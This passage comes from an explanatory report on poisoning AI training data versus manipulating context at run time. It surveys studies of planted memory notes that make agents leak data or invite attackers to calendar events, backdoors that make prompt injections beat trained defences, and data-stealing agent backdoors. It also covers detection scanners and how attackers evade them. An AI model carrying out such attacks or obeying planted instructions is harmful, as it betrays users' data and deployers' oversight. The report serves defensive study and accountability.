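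A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can apply a removal method but can't yet test whether it worked. Rachapudi and colleagues could measure a success rate of 1% because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. If the trigger becomes known, a deployer can filter it out of the model's input while waiting for a repair. This would work for a string of rare characters, which no honest user needs, but not for a company's name in a file path, because the agent needs the path to do its job.

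## Where the two attacks overlap: stored memory, planted triggers and reused logs

Filtering a known trigger out of a model's input counters damage in the weights by changing the context. Overlaps like this support the view that training-data poisoning and context-time manipulation are becoming a single threat. It rests on three claims: assistants store text they have read, attackers can set off backdoors through the context, and developers train new models on records of what older ones read and wrote. The evidence for the first two claims is much stronger than for the third.

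### How one page can affect later sessions

An assistant with a memory keeps a store of notes, M, between sessions. Let W be whatever writes new notes, and R whatever picks out notes for a new request. If the assistant reads x today and receives the request x′ next week, then

M′ = M ∪ W(x, M)

y = f(θ, c + R(x′, M′), x′)

The weights θ are the same in both sessions, so this is still context-time manipulation. But if x included a hostile web page, the attacker's words can appear in next week's context even if nobody reopens the page. For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the note, retrieve it and act on it.

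Dash and colleagues describe four ways a planted note can get into an assistant's stored memory. The assistant may follow a direct instruction to remember something. It may already be instructed to save whatever seems relevant, so a planted "fact" can be saved without a further instruction. When a session grows too long, the software may condense it into notes, and a claim the attacker has repeated across several documents can seem important enough to keep. Some agents also turn a finished task into a written procedure for next time, including any steps that came from the attacker. If the agent later refines its procedures, it treats each run that ends without an error as evidence that every step was right.

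Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's content, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in the agent's stored memory. Attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. Agents that wrote and retrieved notes more readily were easier to attack.

### Writing, retrieval and use measured separately

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested each step separately. Their attacker controls one document that a user gives to the assistant, but can't see the assistant's memory and takes no part in later sessions. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false note about the user, such as that they prefer one brand or want all exported files sent to a certain address. The researchers had one language model write the hidden text and another criticise the failed attempts, until they had a template that worked across many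 documents and false notes.

They tried the template on 700 pairs of documents and notes. In 200 pairs, the note was meant to change an agent's actions, and in the other 500 it was meant to change how an assistant talks or what it believes. They then opened new sessions without the document, and half of the requests in those sessions were on the same subject as the note. The table gives results for notes meant to change actions, models that write their own memory, and later requests on the note's subject.

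| Model | Note written | Retrieved, once written | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differ mostly in what they save. Sonnet 4.6 seldom wrote the note and often refused openly, but once the note was in its context, the model acted on it more often than not. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer notes in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

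Multiplying across the rows gives about 79% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for these notes, so the simple product is too high for at least some models. When the later request was unrelated to the note, the whole attack worked at most 5.0% of the time.

The researchers also took 25 attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The results show that the weakness exists outside the laboratory, but they aren't success rates for the products, because the researchers picked attacks that were known to work.

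### An attack on two complete agents

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) attacked OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results don't show how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models.

The researchers hid a rule in 360 text, PDF and image files. Each file also contained a quiz question that the user wanted answered, but the rule applied to a later, unrelated task. In one version, the agent was to invite the attacker to every calendar event it created. The researchers then started a new session, gave the agent an ordinary task of the kind the rule covered, and checked whether it leaked the user's information.

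| Agent | Rule written to memory | Rule carried out in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.7% | 55.5% |
| Claude Code | 66.9% | 81.7% |

The first rate is a share of the files that the agent read, and the second is a share of the new sessions. Claude Code carried out the rule in a larger share of sessions than the share of files from which it had stored one. The second test therefore seems to have started with the rule already in memory. If so, the risk to a user who opens one hostile file is closer to the product of the two rates:

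OpenClaw: 0.737 × 0.555 ≈ 41%

Claude Code: 0.669 × 0.817 ≈ 55%

The rule worked less often when the agents did other work between the two sessions. The researchers had the agents answer questions about five clean files before the triggering job. The success rate ended lower in all eight combinations of agent and job, by 3 to 37 percentage points, though Huang and colleagues see no consistent decline because some rates rose along the way. The highest remaining success rate was 93.3%, for calendar events on Claude Code.

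### Which memory designs and defences matter

*MemoryDojo* compares five memory systems under the same attack. The researchers added one hostile instruction, worded to suit each system, to a tool result in the first task. They then let the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, continue working and measured the share of later tasks in which it did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Instruction retrieved | Instruction carried out | Carried out after a long history |
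|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | Layered notes, with a core that stays in the context | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% |

Graphiti stored the instruction every time but rarely retrieved it. In one run the researchers inspected, the store held the instruction word for word, but the search returned short facts that left it out.

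For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. They also mixed tasks from email, travel, banking and workplace chat, which lowered the rates somewhat even without the history. Letta changed the most. In mixed tasks without the history, it carried out the instruction about 15% of the time, however many sessions had passed. With the history, it never did, probably because the new instruction no longer got into the core notes. An assistant that has worked for someone for a year may therefore be harder to poison than a new one, though this depends heavily on the design.

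*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested three simpler memory designs with ten models. Stores that kept text whole were the most vulnerable and those that split it into separate facts were the least, which fits the low rates for Mem0 and Graphiti.

The same study shows where defences run out. With no defence, poisoned memory produced the attacker's answer to 62.55% of test questions on average. The researchers then added a check on each note before it entered the store:

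| Type of poison | No defence | With a check before storage |
|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful note | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Several notes that do harm only together | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| A note that does harm only in a later situation | 76.7% | 27.8% |

The check is applied to each note separately, when it arrives. A note announcing a new server and another giving its address may both look harmless, but cause harm when the agent retrieves them together. The best combination of defences reduced the overall rate to 10.7%.

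Warnings in the prompt are less dependable. Pulipaka and colleagues told the assistants not to save notes in response to instructions in outside documents, and used automatic search to refine the wording. On Kimi-K2.6, the share of conversational notes that got through fell from 95.0% to 6.2%, then rose to 64.6% after the attacker tuned the text against the warning. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero. Huang and colleagues put a similar reminder before and after the user's request. It kept nearly all rules in images and PDFs out of memory, but stopped far fewer of those in plain text. It had almost no effect on a rule already in memory, which OpenClaw followed in 97.8% of calendar sessions without the reminder and 96.7% with it.

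So the defences that work best act before the note is stored or before the agent can use it. PerMIT does the latter by withholding outside text until somebody confirms it. Jiang and colleagues report no successful attacks on it in Trojan Hippo, a test in which one tool result plants an instruction for a later session. They also prove that outside text can reach a sensitive action only after confirmation. The proof does not cover whether the person or model confirming the text makes the right decision, and after one approval the agent may reuse the same text with the same tool.

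### What still separates a poisoned memory from poisoned weights

A note that does nothing until the user creates a calendar event behaves much like a backdoor, except that an operator can open the store, read the note and remove it. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of removal by replaying poisoned sessions without the attacker's notes. Between 88.9% and 95.7% of the poisoned answers became correct, depending on the type of poison. This required no training, but the researchers already knew which notes to remove, and an operator would have to find them.

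Deleting the first note may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note may write a record of what it did, and that record also contains what the attacker wanted. *MemoryDojo* traces such copies in all five systems. With the tuned instructions, at least one copy was present in 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which poison turned up. A user who finds one strange note should therefore also look for later records that repeat its content.

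A poisoned memory also affects fewer people than a poisoned general model, because it usually belongs to one user. The bank's store of past cases is shared, so a false case there can affect any of the bank's customers, but not other businesses that use the same general model. Sharing memory more widely would increase the damage, so Jiang and colleagues let a note circulate without further checks only after enough users or agents have confirmed it. In trials with up to 90 agents, none of the direct injections they tried reached that stage.

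### Backdoors that make injections work

An attacker with access to both the training data and the context can poison the data to prepare for an attack through the context. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Each poisoned example contained two harmless instructions, one of them wrapped in a trigger, and the sample answer followed only the wrapped one. A model that learns this pattern will ignore its user's request and follow whatever instruction is wrapped in the trigger. The attacker can therefore choose the instruction later and put it on a web page, even years after the poisoning, as long as the backdoor is still there.

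The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. To simulate a careful developer, they then trained the models further with StruQ or SecAlign, two defences that teach a model to follow the original instruction and ignore any instructions in the data. They used five known types of injection for comparison. Each test prompt counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the reply contained the answer to the injected instruction.

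| Task for the injected instruction | Test prompts | Best ordinary injection | Injection with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the user a phishing address | 500 | 39.4% | 96.4–100% |
| Write an advertisement | 500 | 18.0% | 50–100% |
| Answer an unrelated question | 160 | 32.5% | 90.0–99.4% |
| Reveal a password in the system prompt | 208 | 55.8% | 59.1–88.9% |

All these rates are for models with one of the trained defences. The figure for ordinary injections is the highest across all the models and both defences, and the backdoor ranges cover the same combinations. Against SecAlign, at most 0.4% of ordinary phishing injections succeeded, but at least 97.8% of backdoored ones did. The backdoor raised the success rate least where the defence was already weak. Mistral with SecAlign revealed the password in response to about half of ordinary injections and 63.5% of backdoored ones.

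Using one model and the phishing task, Chen and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 0.5% worked about as well as 2%. At 0.1%, or about 100 examples, the attack succeeded around 70% of the time with no defence and around 7% after StruQ. A hundred examples, close to the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5-turbo, were therefore enough to plant a backdoor in these tests. But that backdoor did not survive training against injection, which gives an attacker another reason to use more than the minimum. The models Chen and colleagues tested are small and several years old, so the threshold for a current model could be quite different.

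With this attack, training version F to ignore instructions in complaints would not protect the bank if the attacker had poisoned the training set first. He would need to get his examples into that set and later send an email, so the bank would have two chances to catch him.

Other designs remove the second step. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes an agent backdoor whose first trigger is a rare phrase in the user's request and whose later triggers come from what the agent finds in its environment. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the user of a coding agent makes a harmless request, such as a search for unfinished work, and the tool's reply contains the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses the subject of the user's question as the trigger. Its poisoned examples, 2,500 for each trigger, train the agent to read the notes from its current session and send them out in a request that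 looks like an ordinary search. This attack poisons the weights, and the context supplies both the trigger and the data to be stolen. An operator who watched only for injected instructions would find none, because the text that triggers the backdoor need not tell the agent to do anything.

### When logs become training data

If the bank trained version F on version P's logged decisions, what version F learned would depend on where the attacker had interfered. Suppose a customer added a sentence to his own emails that made version P mark them urgent. The log would contain his emails with that sentence and the label "urgent", along with honest complaints that have correct labels and no such sentence. Training on this log could give version F a backdoor triggered by the sentence, even though the customer only wanted a quick reply.

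If he had instead got false cases into the store, the log would contain ordinary complaints about missing money labelled as routine, and version F could learn the mistake without any trigger. The store would also produce more poisoned examples than the emails. At five mislabelled complaints a day, the log would contain 90 after 18 working days. Correct cases from before the attack would counteract these, and staff might have fixed some of the labels, so the bank can't tell from that count alone whether version F would learn the mistake.

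Methods for learning from logs already exist. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) updates a model from records of the user's task, the model's answer and the user's next message, on the grounds that a correction in the context improves answers only while it stays there. The method tries to keep only the changes that the feedback supports and to apply them only to suitable tasks. But dishonest users can also supply feedback. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that attackers who game such feedback "could gradually shift model behavior" without breaking into the developer's systems, though it presents this as a possibility, not a result.

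The survey by Li and colleagues covers research on this route for records of agents at work. Developers increasingly collect these records on a large scale or take them from public repositories. If an attacker has planted material upstream, the records carry the poisoned behaviour into the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues call this "environment-mediated poisoning" and consider effective defence an open problem. Other evidence also makes the later steps plausible, since fine-tuning on a modest number of bad examples has repeatedly been enough to plant a backdoor.

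Web text is a slower route into training data. Injected instructions have reached the raw material for pretraining, since Google found its examples by searching Common Crawl, and some probably pass the developers' filters. But an instruction meant to steer an agent that opens a page may have no effect on a model trained on that page. In the experiment with pretraining backdoors, even text written to poison the model mostly failed when it had the wrong form.

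The overlap has therefore been demonstrated for stored memory, including in products that people use, and for backdoored injection in small models. An attack that passes through logs into a publicly used model is still a projection, though a reasonable one, and no such case is well known. It would be harder to undo than a poisoned memory because, besides deleting the false case, the bank would have to find the distorted decisions in the log and fine-tune version F again.

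## How each attack can be detected

The bank can remove distorted decisions from version F's training set only after someone notices a problem. A defender can look for poisoning in the training data, in the finished model, or in the model's behavior once it is in service. An injection doesn't exist until the system is running, so there is less time to catch it. But its text must be in the context to work, so software can keep a copy of it.

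### In the training data

Crude poisoning is easy to detect. Suppose a fifth of the bank's complaints are urgent, and the dishonest employee has put the same odd phrase into 90 complaints and labelled all 90 "routine". If the phrase had nothing to do with urgency, the chance of 90 routine labels would be 0.8⁹⁰, or about 2 in a billion. A program that lists phrases found under only one label would include it. The list would also contain harmless phrases, such as "change of address", so a person would have to review it.

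Poison with no repeated phrase is much harder to filter. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German each looked harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) hid a preference in ordinary text. A system prompt told a "teacher" model to answer briefly and to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom. The teacher then answered the requests in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. They then had GPT-5.1-mini read each remaining answer three times, and deleted the answer if the model found a trace of the preference in any reading. A typical surviving answer defined an API as "A software intermediary."

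Student models that trained on these answers picked up the preference anyway. The main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, and the targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Each student answered 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite ...", and the measure was how often it named the target. The preference transferred in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, while students trained on clean answers almost never named the target. In earlier work, subliminal learning had mostly failed unless teacher and student were copies of the same model, but here a preference passed from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1.

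Draganov and colleagues then tried eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. One filter compared word counts with those in a reference set, and another used GPT-5.1-mini to judge the examples. Both had an ordinary version and an "oracle" version with knowledge that no real defender would have. The oracle judge had a full description of the attack, including the target. Another defence rewrote every answer, four looked for statistical outliers, and the last was a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets. The table gives the share of the 50 questions to which the student answered with the target.

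| Student | Target | Random 10% removed | Judge told about the attack | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
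| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as the filters flagged in clean data. The same kind of judge found every example in several older attacks, so a bad set-up doesn't explain its failure here. Rewriting never removed a preference completely, but it cut the Reagan preference in GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%, which is more than the "marginal" effect that Draganov and colleagues attribute to even the best defences. The classifier stopped one attack, cutting the preference for Stalin to 0%, but left the preferences from the other three at 34% to 56%.

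The attacker in these experiments had a large advantage because the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. The attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Someone who can add only a few hundred documents to a web crawl probably can't use this method. It suits a supplier who sells a developer a whole set of sample answers, or whoever controls the model that writes them. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human readers would notice anything wrong with the examples.

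### In the finished model

A defender who can't find the poisoned data can still examine the model trained on it. When Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a GPT-5 judge flagged the model as suspicious in every evaluation of the simple attack, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations. A defender usually needs the trigger to find a backdoor, and the questions worked much less well on a second version of the attack, which made the model favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

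Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built to recover triggers. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poison. The researchers give the suspect model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for picking tokens. Much of what comes out resembles the training examples. Software collects the strings that keep recurring and places pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. Each candidate trigger x gets a score,

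L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

averaged over several questions, with γ, δ and ζ as fixed weightings. A real trigger should give a low score for three reasons. The question's tokens draw little on the trigger's tokens, the model's next words become more predictable, and the usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner tries out the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

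The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. These are strong results for a method that needs no training data and no guess about the trigger, but the 47 poisoned models had only two triggers between them. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would flag none of the 13 about one time in eighteen, since 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055. For insecure code, the scanner's last step counted security flaws, so somebody had to suspect that the backdoor affected code.

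The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train this tolerance away, and Souly and colleagues saw it fade by itself during clean training. Triggers that are topics rather than specific strings are a bigger problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor tied to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested simple sampling, not the full scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one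 of several layers of defence.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. Their triggers range from a single word to a style of writing. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found one. They kept finding jailbreaks, which would have worked even if nobody had poisoned the model.

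Brute force did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test shows only that a defender could recognise it if it was among the tokens tried. Trying every token individually is easy enough, but two-token triggers would be much harder to find, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. Ranking first isn't always strong evidence either, because in one model 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour.

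Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by up to 10 points, whereas the agent backdoors described earlier barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. They measured the shift against a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

### Reading the weights

A defender with the original general model can look directly at what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model at all. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference in one early part of the network, and x_k the internal representation of token k at that point, measured in the original model. The statistic is

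σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖, averaged over the matrices there

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

σ(k) measures how much the change in the weights affects the handling of token k. By itself it is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tunes the original model several times on clean data and computes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of the same measurement. A token with a high z(k) is one that this particular fine-tuning treated unusually. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" came first out of 49,152.

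The top token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed in both cases where the attacker knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low, which the attacker did without weakening the backdoor. One independent researcher tested this on two very small models, using a synthetic task about capital cities, so the method is an interesting lead but not yet a tool.

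*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods that look at changes in weights, internal activity and outputs, using backdoors in one model with 4 billion weights. The best weight-based method placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, but the researchers had chosen that word in advance, which an auditor can't do. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that looked for the trigger ranked it just as high in the controls, so it was finding what the model had learned to notice, not necessarily a backdoor. Khilar partly guards against this by including decoy phrases with honest answers. No method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both evasions they tried.

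| Work | What the defender must have | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 47 poisoned and 13 clean models, up to 14 billion weights |
| Hughes and colleagues | The weights and the behaviour to look for | About 800 models, up to 70 billion weights |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | Mainly two models with well under a billion weights |
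| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The weights and the original model | Backdoors in one model with 4 billion weights |

The bank could use any of these methods on version F if it has the model's files. Comparing version F with the general model it started from would reveal only poison from the bank's own data, because poison from pretraining is in both models. The bank can't scan version P, because it only rents access to somebody else's model.

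Two other studies suggest caution about results on backdoors that researchers plant themselves. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues) found that detectors did much worse when the attacker had trained the model on the poisoned data more or less intensively than standard tests assume. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful action and searched for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement about the year. Their search worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

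### While the model is in use

Once the model is in service, the defender no longer has to guess the trigger, because somebody will supply it, but does have to recognise that the model has reacted. One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes that recognised triggered behaviour in one backdoored model, even though their training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Their AUROC was over 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation for a language-switching backdoor in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Only someone who runs the model can use such methods, so the bank in version P again cannot.

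*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour et al., 2025) describes a detector that measures how far the meaning of an answer has moved from normal answers, which takes less than a second per query. On one model with 8 billion weights, it caught 85% of triggered cases with no false alarms. The reported accuracy of 92.5% implies that half of the test cases were triggered (0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 100%). In real use, almost no queries would be triggered, so even with a false-alarm rate too low to show up in that test, most alarms could be false.

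A defender can also monitor what the model tries to do, without examining its internals. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent to make one extra tool call, which sends out login details, whenever the system date is in 2026. The date is in every context that year and looks ordinary, so a search for suspicious text would find nothing. But the login details have to leave through a tool call, and the paper's defences inspect those calls. The same checks could catch an agent misled by an injection.

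### Finding an injection in time

An operator who saves the full context has a record of any injection in it, and can search that record for known phrases, compare it with other attacks and run it again. No equivalent record exists for poisoned weights, and the attacker's documents may have been lost among trillions of training tokens years earlier.

The text may be on file without anyone having read it. The bank built a sorter so that staff wouldn't have to read every complaint on the day it arrives. An attack may also be designed to keep people from looking, like the attacks in the public competition that counted only if the model's reply concealed them. An injection can also be hard to recognize because it doesn't have to include an instruction. A false past case in the bank's store contains only a complaint and the wrong label.

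Some operators run a detector, usually a second model that scores each incoming text and raises an alarm above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest messages. Complaints are especially difficult because honest customers give instructions too, such as "Please treat this as urgent and ignore my last email" in a message to a bank. Operators who have access to the model's internal activity may be able to use that as well. Pulipaka and colleagues found that successful memory attacks were associated with more attention to the attacker's words relative to the rest of the document, and they consider detection with probes promising. Both kinds of detector do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

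### False alarms in a million complaints

Suppose the bank gets a million complaints a year, 100 of them contain an injection, and its detector catches 90% of those. If r is the share of complaints with an injection, h the share of injections caught and f the share of honest complaints flagged by mistake, then

share of alarms that are real = h·r / (h·r + f·(1 − r))

With f = 1%, the detector flags 9,999 honest complaints and 90 attacks, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is for an attack. The other rows change only f.

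| Honest complaints flagged | False alarms a year | All alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 137 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 28 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 every two days | 47% |

These rates are illustrative, since the real rate depends on the detector and on how the bank's customers write. For comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues cite a monitor for backdoor triggers, a different task, that stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A rate that looks excellent in a paper could therefore mean thousands of false alarms a year for the bank. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the bank would have to run the detector on about 30,000 honest complaints without a false alarm. It has enough old complaints to do that, provided none of them contain hidden injections.

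The harm from false alarms depends on what the bank does with flagged complaints. If it blocked them all, a 1% rate would turn away about 10,000 honest customers a year. If it sent them to a member of staff, 28 extra complaints a day would be manageable. However, a customer who wanted someone to read his complaint that day could then include a deliberately clumsy injection to get it flagged. Staff would have to return such complaints to the queue they belong in.

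False alarms are less of a problem for a scanner that looks for poisoned models, because the bank would scan a new version of F perhaps once a year. A false-alarm rate of 20% would mean one wasted investigation every five years. The same rate would make the scanner useless for a public library with thousands of models.

### Working out what happened

Catching an attack before it does harm means judging every complaint as it arrives. An investigation afterwards starts with a complaint already known to have been mishandled, so false alarms hardly matter. It comes too late to help that customer, but it can find the others who were affected.

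For version P, the investigator loads the saved context and runs the model several times, because the choice of tokens is partly random. If the mistake recurs, he removes parts of the context until it stops. If one false demonstration out of 16 caused the mistake, he can rule out half of the remaining ones each round and find it in four rounds. If several false demonstrations act together, removing one may change nothing, so he would have to try combinations. He can then search a year of logs for every other complaint the sorter handled with the false text in its context. These steps require the bank to have saved the full context, since a log with only the complaint and the label doesn't show which 16 cases the software drew. The developer may also have withdrawn that version of the model, which would prevent the investigator from running it again.

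Replaying an answer can also expose a trigger, but the investigator may not recognize it as one. If removing an odd phrase from a complaint changes the label from "routine" to "urgent", the phrase could be an injection or a backdoor trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the general point that compromised weights, stored context and surrounding software can all leave the same record of actions but require different forensic evidence. The investigator can test the complaint on an unrelated model. An injection often works on more than one model, while a trigger should do nothing in a model that never trained on the poison. The result is only a hint, since many injections also work on just one model.

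Replaying a complaint reveals even less when the poison has no trigger. If version F treats every disputed card payment as routine, removing words from one complaint shows only that the model reacts to the subject. The bank could detect the pattern by having staff relabel a sample of old complaints and comparing their labels with the model's for each subject. It could then look up the card complaints among its 10,000 training examples, see that the labels were wrong, and perhaps find out who had entered them.

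The bank can't do this for the general model behind version P, but it can send the developer the complaint, the odd phrase and the wrong answer. Only the developer can search the training data for the phrase. The search can find the poison only if the developer kept the data and the poison contains the phrase.

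## Who is responsible for preventing each attack and for its harm

If the developer finds the odd phrase in its training data, the bank will want the developer to pay for the complaints that went to the wrong queue. The company that has to pay may not be the one that could have stopped the attack, or the one the law required to try. With version P, the bank can't check the training data of the model it rents, but its customers will still expect the bank to put things right.

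### Who is able to prevent each attack

Each entry point belongs to somebody who can make it harder to use.

| Party | What it controls | Against poisoning | Against context-time manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The examples it collects, writes or labels | Check contributors and record who supplied what | Little |
| Model developer | Pretraining data, later training and the weights | Filter and keep the data, examine the finished model | Train the model to resist and publish how often it fails |
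| Fine-tuner | The fine-tuning set and the choice of starting model | Check labels and keep a clean copy of the model | Avoid weakening the model's resistance |
| Deployer | The prompt, stored cases, tools, permissions and logs | Choose the model and limit its actions | Limit what the model reads and does |
| Tool provider | What the tool returns | Little | Screen or mark text written by outsiders |
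| User | Their own messages and connected accounts | Give honest feedback | Connect fewer accounts and check actions before approving them |

With version F, the bank both fine-tunes and deploys the model. Companies that handle training data have most of the power to prevent poisoning. Power over the context is spread more widely, but the deployer has the most because it decides what the model reads and what it may do.

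### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name. Its rules on security against attack apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 15*, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. "Where appropriate", the safeguards must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

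The list doesn't name prompt injection, but an email that tricks a model into misfiling a complaint fits the last phrase well. A dishonest employee is a harder case because he may not count as an unauthorised third party. His relabelled complaints would still be data poisoning, which the article lists without specifying who the attacker must be. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This is similar to the problem of training version F on version P's logs.

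The provider of the finished system is therefore responsible for guarding against both attacks. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the proposed Act, explains that the requirement applies to the whole system. A company that builds a high-risk system on a rented model would have to guard against poison in data it has never seen. Article 25 partly makes up for this. The amended text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, says that the system's provider and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give.

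None of this is binding yet. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, postponed most of the high-risk duties.

| Rule | Who it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | The model's provider | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
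| Article 15, stand-alone high-risk systems | The system's provider | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, AI in products such as medical devices | The system's provider | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some others | Covers products first supplied after 8 December 2026 |

For now, the Act affects the developers of general models more than the companies that build with them. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027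 to comply.

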